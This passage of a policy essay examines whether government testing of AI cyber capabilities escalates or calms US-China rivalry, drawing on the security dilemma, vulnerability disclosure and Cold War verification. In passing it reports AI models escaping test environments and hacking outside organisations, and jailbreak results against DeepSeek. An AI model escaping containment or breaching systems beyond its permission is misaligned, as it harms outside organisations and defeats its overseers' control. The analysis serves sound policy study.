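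The Americans and British could not easily tell what the Soviets were doing either. Part of the Soviet programme belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, and the same institutes often did both defensive and offensive research. Western intelligence on the programme remained poor until the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain in 1989. A Chinese analyst who doubts that an American testing programme is defensive can cite the Soviet programme, which hid weapons research behind a peaceful purpose.

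### Breaking in to defend yourself

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) applied the security dilemma to hacking. A state that wants the option of a cyber attack has to break into its rival's networks in advance, because finding a way in takes time. A state that cares only about defence also has a reason to break in, because it can then see what the rival's hackers are preparing. According to Lawfare's summary, states therefore enter foreign networks whenever they can, but treat intrusions into their own as threats.

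The victim of a network intrusion can usually see that someone has broken in, but not why. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, officials who discover an intruder may decide that an attack is coming, perhaps very soon, or that the rival is only preparing for an emergency. Their judgment depends on how much they trust the other state and how important the network is. Defense One (2017) gives the example of American implants in Russian systems. Even if the United States put them there to deter an attack, a later president could use them to attack Russia.

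Testing a model on a simulated network should alarm a rival less than this, because nobody has broken into anything and the rival has no intruder to find or code to study. But the most useful simulation for a military attacker or defender would copy a real foreign network, and spies might have to break into the original to build the copy. So better tests could lead to more of the intrusions that Buchanan worries about. A test network modelled on an American power company doesn't create this problem.

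Buchanan's remedies include stronger basic defences and better relations between governments. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell* lists another: a state can report unknown flaws in software so that the makers can fix them. This signals peaceful intentions more convincingly than a statement does, because the state gives up a way of attacking anyone who installs the patch.

### Keeping or reporting a flaw

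The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it secret, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its rules in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board of officials from security, intelligence and civilian departments. The NSA provides the board's secretariat. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or law enforcement. If members can't agree, they vote. Each year they review the flaws they have kept secret.

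EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, is the best-known example of a government hacking tool that others obtained and used. The NSA used it for about five years, according to former officials. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The group published the exploit in April, and in May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries, according to the Modern War Institute's *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.

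Keeping the flaw secret left American hospitals and companies exposed along with everyone else's. But the patch had been available for two months when WannaCry struck, so much of the damage happened because people had not installed it. Reporting the flaw earlier would have given them more time, though some would still have been slow to install the patch.

The procedure offers a rival only modest reassurance. Its rules exempt some flaws that the government learns about under confidentiality agreements with companies or foreign partners, and it isn't clear whether that exemption would cover a flaw found by an unreleased AI model during an NSA review. The government may also keep flaws that do go through review. The NSA said in 2015 that it had reported 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. Anthropic's partners found roughly 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos. If the NSA reviewed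 that many and reported the same share, it would keep about 900, and a foreign government would care much more about those than about the rest.

A board of officials also can't examine thousands of flaws one by one. The government could instead promise to report every flaw found in a model review, as CSIS recommends. This would be easier to explain to Beijing than a case-by-case judgment. Software makers could confirm that they were receiving reports, but not that they were receiving all of them.

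### What an AI evaluation looks like from outside

No single feature proves that a model evaluation is defensive. The table lists the main features an outsider might notice and why each could mislead.

| What an outsider notices | How it looks | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian body runs the test | Defensive | Military agencies may still get the results |
| Evaluators publish their methods | Defensive | They may run other tests in secret |
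| Software makers issue patches afterwards | Defensive | The government may have kept the most useful flaws |
| The tasks are classified | Offensive | Defenders also hide which attacks they can detect |
| Military staff take part | Offensive | Armed forces have their own networks to protect |
| Safeguards are off | Offensive | Defenders need to know what a thief could do with the model |

An analyst should give less weight to a feature of defensive testing if weapons programmes would often have it too. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an American testing programme is mainly for attack. Learning that the safeguards were off shouldn't change this estimate if both kinds of programme would always turn them off. Now suppose that patches follow the tests, as they would with 90% of defensive programmes and 45% of offensive ones, since attackers can give away flaws they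 don't need. The estimate falls to about 18%. If the analyst could confirm that the Americans had reported every flaw, and only 10% of offensive programmes would do that, it would fall to about 5%.

These percentages are invented, but they show why safeguards-off testing causes more argument than it should. Serious evaluators on both sides need to do it, so it is weak evidence of their intentions. How they use the results is much better evidence, but outsiders can see only part of that use, and the most reassuring fact, that nobody kept a flaw to exploit later, is the hardest to prove.

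Britain's Zero Energy test looks more defensive than the NSA's benchmark because a science department ran it and published the result. But the NCSC, which reviewed the test's design, is part of GCHQ, a British agency that also spies on foreign communications, as the NSA does.

A vague warning can look like a threat. American companies could take the NSA's December 2026 notice about unnamed cryptography as advice to prepare, but a Chinese official might equally well conclude that the NSA could now read more of China's messages. Accidents can also be mistaken for attacks. AI agents under test reached real outside systems in 2026, and a victim can't easily tell a containment failure from a deliberate attack.

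### How Beijing is likely to read the tests

There is little direct public evidence of how Chinese officials interpret American model testing. Their statements about related American work suggest they would not readily accept a defensive explanation, at least in public. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. If officials believe the accusation, they already regard the NSA, which sets the AI threshold, as an attacker.

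China has also used American secrecy about biological research in its diplomacy. In March 2022 its foreign ministry repeated Russian claims about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and demanded that the United States explain its biological work abroad. It complained that Washington had blocked an inspection system for two decades, referring to the draft agreement that Bush rejected in 2001. The United Nations said it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Chinese officials may not have believed the claims, but the lack of inspections made them harder to dismiss.

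American analysts are just as suspicious of China. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required technology companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The Chinese government says the rule is meant to get the flaws fixed, but Microsoft suggested in 2022 that it could help the government stockpile them for attacks. A Chinese analyst could raise the same suspicion about a review that gives the NSA 30 days with a model before other partners receive it.

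Public accusations don't reliably show what officials believe, since both governments gain from making the other look aggressive. Chinese intelligence may know more about American testing than Chinese diplomats admit, just as Khrushchev knew more than he admitted about American estimates of his missiles. Even so, another American statement that the tests are defensive would probably persuade few people in Beijing. Chinese companies could judge for themselves whether they were receiving fixes for serious flaws found in NSA reviews, if someone told them where the fixes came from.

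## What governments did after the tests of 2025 and 2026

Beijing will probably judge American testing by what the US government does afterwards, and the two main arguments about testing can be judged the same way. If testing lowers the risk of an arms race, alarming results should lead to patches, stronger defences and limits on release. If it raises the risk, they should lead to military buying and to rivals arming themselves.

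Between September 2025 and early December 2026, there were public examples of every item on that list except the last. But in the same months, companies announced alarming models, AI agents broke into real networks, and cheap Chinese models won American customers, so many of the responses that followed a test had another likely cause.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, is the clearest case of officials publicly using a government test. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest gap was in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which gets around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8%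 for the American models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware (2025), he also warned against letting "our adversaries" control AI. He was telling customers to buy American AI, which is not a defensive or military measure.

The rivalry also came before the test. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI already had to evaluate Chinese frontier models, publish the results, and assess the state of international competition. The evaluation gave officials figures for an argument they were already making. Senator Budd later cited it to argue for CAISI itself in his June 2026 letter, and sent a copy to the director of the NSA.

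Critics of testing expect a large measured lead to harden American policy. In December 2025, less than three months after Lutnick's statement, the administration instead agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for the sales for months. That lobbying is enough to explain the decision without assuming that the government relaxed its policy because it was ahead, though the test result may have made the decision easier to defend.

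### Mythos in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 had a much greater effect than any earlier government test. Anthropic's partners supplied the early patches, and Anthropic set the early limits on access.

The US government's most visible response was to arrange more testing. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* links CAISI's 5 May agreements to official alarm about Mythos, but also reports that the agreements fulfilled a July 2025 pledge. Mythos probably sped up agreements that officials already intended to make.

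In the week before CAISI's announcement, the Pentagon said seven AI companies had agreed to let it use their technology on classified networks. It wanted a wider range of suppliers. Anthropic was not one of the seven, because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The agreements therefore left out Mythos, the model that had caused the alarm, so they are poor evidence that a demonstration creates demand. The NSA's reported use of Mythos is better evidence.

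The Cyber Command task force on classified networks is also better evidence. The Decoder, citing Politico, reports that the immediate trigger for the task force was the arrival of models that find security flaws faster than the best human hackers. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, called the task force a necessity and said AI was becoming essential to both offensive and defensive operations. Critics of testing predict a similar response to government tests, but in this case Anthropic and OpenAI had demonstrated the capability themselves.

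### How the June order was made

The same alarm led to Executive Order 14409. In early May, Gold reported that Mythos had helped prompt the White House to consider a formal review of new models, a departure from its light-touch approach. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and an early draft would have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The version Trump signed in June made them voluntary.

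A company's announcement led the government to set up more tests, so the order should not be counted as an effect of government testing. Its defensive measures still fit what supporters of testing hope for. The order told CISA to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies and to offer more help to states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure.

Three days later, Memorandum 11 directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Both documents probably reflect the administration's existing view that AI was useful to the United States but dangerous in other hands. Their timing does not prove that testing leads to arming. NSA reviews under the order had not begun, so there were no results to respond to, and officials could hardly have written the memorandum in three days.

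### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the Five Eyes warning

The harshest limit on release so far was on Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In June the administration barred "foreign nationals" from using Fable, according to The Guardian's *AI models that can take down governments and business months away* (2026). The ban was part of the export-control action that took both models off the market for nineteen days. The Congressional Research Service treats the suspension as a separate approach from the voluntary order and notes that Congress may want to consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to cooperate.

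While officials were still arguing about Anthropic's models, OpenAI made its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that it beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. A rule based on measured capability would presumably have treated similar models alike. Tighter control over who could use OpenAI's model might explain the difference in treatment, as might Anthropic's bad relations with the government. Shortly before Mythos Preview came out, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label.

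Reports differ on why parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month. One headline blamed White House limits, while DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, pointed to the older supply chain dispute. Either way, the government took a strong hacking model away from some of its own intelligence staff. Critics of testing would not have predicted this, and supporters would struggle to call it a calm response to evidence.

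On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that frontier models will probably exceed industry's expectations and transform attack and defence within months. It recommends only defensive steps, such as disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, patching faster, replacing unsupported software, limiting access and rehearsing for a break-in. The agencies admit that none of these steps is new.

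The statement cites no test results and doesn't name China. The agencies that signed it must have had some basis for forecasting that models will surprise the industry. They could have known about unpublished British or American tests, or relied on company briefings or ordinary intelligence. If tests did inform the warning, it's the best example from 2026 of testing working as its supporters hope, though the statement provided no funding and imposed no duties on anyone.

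### Whether the August framework leaves out Chinese models

News reports agree that the August framework exempts open-weight models, but they differ on how the exemption applies to China. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* is a Bloomberg report citing unnamed people familiar with a White House meeting on 4 August. They said officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites American media but emphasizes the exemption for American models. Its headline says the review excludes American open-weight models, and the article says the review covers only closed American models with leading cyber capabilities.

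By Xinhua's account, the framework excludes closed Chinese models, while the Bloomberg report leaves open whether it covers them. Xinhua adds that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities improved sharply.

No official seems to have confirmed either version on the record. The June order doesn't settle the matter because it left the definition of a covered model for later. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* reports that White House and company spokespeople had no immediate comment on the exemption. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, publicly praised the "tremendous role" of open-source AI and said regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. His remarks are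 consistent with an exemption but don't confirm one.

The exemption probably makes little difference to what the US government knows about China, because American testers can download open models anyway. Lobbying and diplomacy each explain the exemption at least as well as CAISI's July finding that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models. Eleven days before the meeting, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, had asked policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Trump was also due to meet Xi Jinping in less than two months.

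Failures in companies' own tests influenced the government during the August debate. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations, which added urgency, according to the Bloomberg report.

### Autumn 2026

After the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and of improper distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026).

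By November the United States had not restricted or penalised Chinese AI companies. Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* says officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because this was less likely than new restrictions to anger industry or Beijing. Two House committee chairmen wanted to go further and ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They worried mainly that American companies were adopting these models because they were cheap and good enough. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese.

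The strongest push for tighter chip controls came in November, after a suspected espionage case involving Nvidia. Lau and colleagues write that the case strengthened efforts to put chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. No test of a Chinese model had produced a comparable effect.

The US administration also asked developers not to give Britain's AISI new models before release, then reversed the request, according to an 11 October *Telegraph* report cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The reason for the request isn't public. If the report is right, officials were willing to keep American models from a close ally's testers, even though British test results would have helped American defenders too.

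Most other responses that autumn were defensive. In October the NSA, CISA and CAISI, under its new name, published guidance on preparing for and handling AI-related incidents, according to NSA (2026). After the summer's break-ins, Senators Cantwell, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked for mandatory standards and independent testing. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that they wanted agencies to check more rigorously whether models can escape their test environments.

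American agencies' call on 2 December for faster upgrades to digital infrastructure does not appear to have been a response to AISI's announcement the day before that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest cyber range. The American statement was about cryptography and followed discoveries that companies had disclosed. According to The Paypers, it also built on a June order about preparing for advanced attacks on encryption.

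### Money, contracts and doctrine

Budgets show little about testing, although they should be better evidence than speeches. The June order relied on existing funds. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new vulnerability clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA and protections for its staff, according to MeriTalk. The proposal would support defence if it passed.

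The publicly known military commitments are the Pentagon's agreements with seven companies and the instruction in Memorandum 11 to adopt the best models quickly. No public American contract, budget line or statement of doctrine appears to cite a government model test as its reason. This is limited evidence that the tests did not influence military decisions, because the documents most likely to cite them would be classified.

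Kosiba said in August that the NSA wants access to all the models, which could support either case. ExecutiveGov reports that access might mean using a model hosted by its developer, running one inside a government system, or testing the security of classified networks, which is a defensive use. Kosiba didn't say whether the voluntary reviews had begun.

Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index is weak evidence that measuring AI models creates demand for weapons. The contractor tested 18 models, gave each a score for finding flaws and a score for progress through an attack, and averaged the two. Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, for an index of 80. Only one of the 18 models could carry out the whole attack, and Booz Allen called for American "overmatch". But the company had that goal before it had the scores, since one of the questions it set out to answer was how the United States could "generate and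 maintain offensive and defensive overmatch". Booz Allen, which sells cyber services, also recommended a binding deadline for critical infrastructure to prepare, so it didn't treat the result purely as a case for offence.

In Britain, the public results of testing have been AISI's reports and warnings from the NCSC. No spending decision or military doctrine has been publicly tied to them, though GCHQ would be unlikely to announce one. China publishes very little about how it spends its military budget, so its published figures wouldn't reveal new funding for AI hacking tools even if the government had added it in response to an American test.

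### The responses sorted

The table gives the main responses, what probably drove each one, and which of the two main cases it fits best.

| Response | Kind | Likely main driver | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's use of the DeepSeek evaluation, 2025 | Commercial warning | Rivalry, with a government test as evidence | Neither |
| Pentagon agreements with seven companies, spring 2026 | Military | A wish for more suppliers | Raises risk |
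| Cyber Command task force, 2026 | Military | Models announced by companies | Raises risk |
| Executive Order 14409, June | Defence and limits on release | Mythos | Lowers risk |
| Memorandum 11, June | Military | A wish to adopt AI faster | Raises risk |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Limit on release | A reported vulnerability, and perhaps the quarrel with Anthropic | Neither |
| Five Eyes warning, June | Defence | Expected progress, possibly informed by tests | Lowers risk |
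| August framework | Early access before release | The June order and the July break-ins | Lowers risk, if results lead to patches |
| Distillation advisory, September | Reaction to a rival | Chinese progress and alleged copying | Neither |
| Guidance on AI incidents, October | Defence | Probably the year's break-ins | Lowers risk |
| Cryptography notice, December | Defence | Discoveries by companies | Lowers risk |

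Defensive responses outnumber military ones, but the count doesn't measure their importance. Agencies can publish guidance with little effort and want the public to read it, while a hacking unit that gets a better model has no reason to announce it.

### The view that testing matters little

Only the first response in the table openly relies on a government test, which suggests that proponents of both main cases exaggerate the effect of testing. On this view, governments react to companies, break-ins and competitors, and would have reacted much the same way without CAISI and AISI.

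Most of what happened in 2026 would have happened without the official tests. Anthropic would still have announced Mythos and briefed senior officials on it. Bankers and ministers would still have been frightened, and some kind of order would probably have followed. Moonshot would still have released Kimi K3, which shook investors' confidence in the American lead, and the Pentagon would still have wanted several AI suppliers.

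If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos in April, another model would probably have caused the same alarm within months. Rosen and Covino call Mythos "one signal in a broader trajectory" and note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar abilities. Axios reports that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to have outperformed it in several tests.

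If this view is right, neither stopping government tests nor expanding them would do much to slow or prevent an arms race. People worried about one should then pay more attention to how companies announce dangerous models and how well they contain them.

Officials can talk about a company's announcement but not about a classified benchmark, which weakens this view. If secret tests influenced five of the ten later responses in the table, and officials had a 10% chance of admitting each influence, there would still be about a 60% chance that none would be admitted. The NSA was reportedly testing Mythos by May, so its results could have affected the order, the memorandum or the Five Eyes warning without anyone saying so.

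Testing may also have changed the details of a government's response without causing it. The White House wanted reviews because it feared Mythos, but the NSA uses its benchmark to decide which models qualify for review. Testing will probably affect such details more from now on, because the reviews began only after the August framework was ready. For most of the period, the American government had one small civilian tester and no regular system for testing new models before release.

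The reported attempt to keep models from AISI is also some evidence against the idea that testing makes no difference, because someone in Washington evidently cared who did it. The pause in CAISI's publications is too. Officials may have had commercial or bureaucratic reasons, though, and the *Telegraph* report doesn't connect the request to arms competition.

The view that testing matters little is convincing for most of the events of 2025 and early 2026. It's much less certain for classified reviews since August, because outsiders know almost nothing about what the NSA found or who used the findings.

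### Reactions in China

There is no public sign that China increased military spending, changed its doctrine or sped up a weapons programme because of an American or British model test. Most of the publicly visible reactions have been American officials responding to Chinese companies' products.

Xinhua's report on the August framework was mild. It described the tests as voluntary, explained what open-weight models are, and mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to break-ins by their own models, but it didn't call the framework a weapons programme. A short news item from a state agency may reflect the approaching summit more than the views of Chinese intelligence, but it doesn't support the claim that the tests caused alarm.

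Chinese hackers became interested in AI without an American test to prompt them. In autumn 2025, months before Mythos or the June order, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model to run most of an espionage campaign. Booz Allen says suspected Chinese operators reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Both cases show that the technology was already in use, but they aren't evidence that a test provoked anyone.

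American experts disagree about whether China has strong AI models that it hasn't made public. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans had the best models, because China might have very good ones in private. Others doubt this because China is short of advanced chips. If the Chinese military did respond to the tests with a secret programme, the public would probably learn of it many years later from a defector or an archive, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

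## Whether rivals can share test results without weakening themselves

The American and Chinese governments could each calm some of the other's fears by sharing their test results. But a report detailed enough to convince a rival may also reveal how an attack worked or which networks are vulnerable. Arms control scholars call this the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspections thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also expose its military secrets.

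### Why states refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often can't safely give inspectors enough access to catch cheating. They use this to explain why rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though doing so could keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but that doesn't explain why rivals don't let inspectors check.

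In one mathematical model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. A deal between them can work only if the watching state is likely enough to detect cheating but doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 100 in total to two states, and a war now would leave the watching state with 60 and the other with 20. The other state could run a secret weapons programme that costs 1 a round, has a 10% chance of success each round, and would raise that state's expected payoff from war from 20 to 70 if it succeeded. One round of cheating is therefore worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The watching state can offer at most 20 for good behaviour, which is the value saved by avoiding war (100 − 60 − 20). The other state loses this reward if the programme succeeds, because success makes it visible,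 or if the watching state detects it first. If d is the chance of detection, the deal needs (0.1 + 0.9d) × 20 to be at least 4, so d must be at least 11%. If the programme's chance of success is 20%, d must be at least 31%.

Spies and satellites may be enough for that. If they aren't, the deal needs inspectors, and what the inspectors learn about bases and defences may raise the value the watching state could expect from a war. Assuming a 1% discount between rounds, the deal fails if that value rises from 60 to more than about 76. With a 20% chance of success, the limit falls to about 71. So if a state can build a weapon quickly, the deal requires closer inspection, but inspection is also less safe.

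If inspectors could learn nothing except whether a state was cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was. The trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets is mildest for things that are large, slow to build and kept apart from other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are big and look nothing like civilian goods. They also expect inspections to do less damage to security in a country where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. By that reasoning, inspecting an American AI company would expose less than inspecting a Chinese military laboratory, though American companies now work on classified networks too.

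Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three historical settings that account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its weaknesses, while France wanted them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers limited only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

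The Iraqi case is ambiguous because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it may also have wanted to protect its ability to do so. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians who oppose arms control can do so easily because states rarely accept inspections strict enough to satisfy them. In a later book, though, Vaynman argues that the uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. An analysis in War on the Rocks of a wide range of cases found that states reached agreements in tense times as well as calmer ones.

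### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply this reasoning to AI in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but a treaty against developing superintelligence could.

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses. It argues that inspectors have to look more closely when they can't easily tell the two uses apart, and that a close look reveals more when armies and businesses use the technology everywhere. General-purpose AI has both problems.

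Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easier to control because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and no economy would yet depend on it. A state could also protect its secrets by keeping the computers that train such a system separate from those that run military AI. A treaty would be worth some exposure, because a race could start a war, produce a system nobody could control, or give a few people unchecked power over their own country.

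They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their table swaps these last two figures, which would contradict their definition.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will, so even very imperfect verification could be enough to support restraint.

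The argument depends heavily on valuing an unopposed win at 2. A government confident that it could control superintelligence might value it at 12, and would then race regardless of what its rival did. Katzke and Futerman answer that a system able to defeat every army would also be the worst one to lose control of. They may be right, but an official who thinks loss of control is very unlikely won't be persuaded.

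It may also be hard to say which projects a treaty covers. Katzke and Futerman would apply it to projects to develop frontier general-purpose systems, which businesses and intelligence agencies were already using by 2026. If superintelligence comes from a series of ordinary improvements, inspectors will have to decide when a commercial model has become a forbidden one. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms made huge data centres unnecessary.

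Even if Katzke and Futerman are right about superintelligence, their optimism doesn't extend to current cyber tests. These tests measure general-purpose models, which Katzke and Futerman expect to be the hardest kind of AI to control. They suggest separate agreements for systems that automate cyber warfare.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it until 1990. Each could detect the other's large tests from abroad, but they disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from its tremor. The rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock under the American test site in Nevada, so a Soviet bomb could look bigger than an American bomb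 of the same size. The Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably broken the limit, while many American seismologists thought officials had misjudged the geology.

American officials wanted to measure Soviet explosions on site with a method called CORRTEX. A team lowers a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable. Electrical pulses sent along the cable show how quickly it shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave and so the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which didn't require foreigners to come so close.

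In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods on one nuclear test in each country. Soviet specialists went to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September.

The trade-off was mild in this case because the treaty had already specified what to measure, and the size of one explosion revealed little to a country that had set off hundreds of its own. The main danger was that equipment near the bomb might pick up other signals, such as the electromagnetic pulse, and reveal something about its design. Detailed rules therefore limited what visitors could measure, and the host could block signals the visitors didn't need. Each side also hosted the other's visitors, so neither took this risk alone. Mikhail Gorbachev's greater openness to inspection also helped, and the same arrangement would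 have been much harder to negotiate five years earlier.

In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed both methods. The treaty came into force in December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test, and the United States stopped testing in 1992, so inspectors hardly used the rules. The personal contacts were more useful. After the Soviet Union broke up, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material in Russia, and some of the people involved had first met through the experiment.

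### Confirming one fact about a warhead

Inspectors who wanted to count warheads had a harder problem. A warhead's radiation can show that it contains plutonium, but a full measurement also reveals how it is built. An information barrier is equipment that takes the full measurement, compares it with agreed limits, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the idea from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. American scientists demonstrated a prototype barrier to Russian experts in 2000. It could check whether a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium, and whether it held more than a certain amount. Scientists from Britain and Norway began building another barrier in the following decade.

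Both sides find such a device hard to trust. The host worries that it might record secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to always show green. Engineers can make it simple enough for both to examine, or build several copies and let the inspector choose which to use and which to take apart. These measures help, but the Trilateral Initiative still ended without a working inspection system, largely for political reasons, as both governments had lost interest.

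In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that never records the secret. Neutrons pass through a warhead into a set of detectors. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring it to a fixed total. If a genuine warhead would add 300 at one spot, the host loads 700, and the inspector sees 1,000. A fake that adds only 250 gives 950. To stop the host from matching the loads to a fake, the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors goes with which object. A genuine warhead produces 1,000 everywhere, apart from random variation, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape.

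Researchers later showed that the method worked on patterns of metal cubes. But it proves only that two objects match, so inspectors still need a warhead they know is real for comparison. They might take one from a deployed missile without warning.

### Four ways to share AI tests

An AI model's test score changes with the tools, budget and instructions that evaluators give it, unlike the yield of an underground nuclear explosion, which has a physical unit. The two governments would therefore have to agree on how to measure before they could argue about the result. The table compares four ways of sharing by what a rival would learn from each.

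| Option | Capability | Technique | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing scores | Roughly what a model did under stated conditions | Little | Little, unless the report explains how safeguards failed |
| Exchanging methods | Nothing directly | A great deal, if the exchange includes tasks and harnesses | Which attacks the other side looks for, and so which it may miss |
| Testing the same open model separately | Nothing new about the model | How skilled the other side's evaluators are, unless both use one set-up | Little |
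| Testing closed models jointly | The most, especially about unreleased models | A great deal, if visitors can read what the model did | Ways round the safeguards, and flaws nobody has patched |

**Publishing scores** is the easiest option, and Britain already does it. But the rival has to take the score on trust and can't tell which results the government has withheld. Readers also learn from a score that a dangerous capability exists, which may encourage others to look for it. Governments can reduce the risk of boasting by publishing the test conditions with the score, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

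The risk of **exchanging methods** depends heavily on what governments share. Rules on how many runs to do and what counts as success give a rival almost nothing it could use in an attack. A finished harness could be the main part of an attack tool. Test tasks fall somewhere in between, because a developer could train its model on them, which would spoil the test and probably make the model better at hacking.

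Testing the same open model separately is the closest equivalent to the 1988 experiment. American and Chinese evaluators would download the model, run it on the same simulated network, and compare results. Because the model is already public, it has no secrets to protect. If the two teams got very different scores, they could work out whether the cause was the budget, the instructions or the way each team counted results, much as seismologists had to account for the geology of Kazakhstan.

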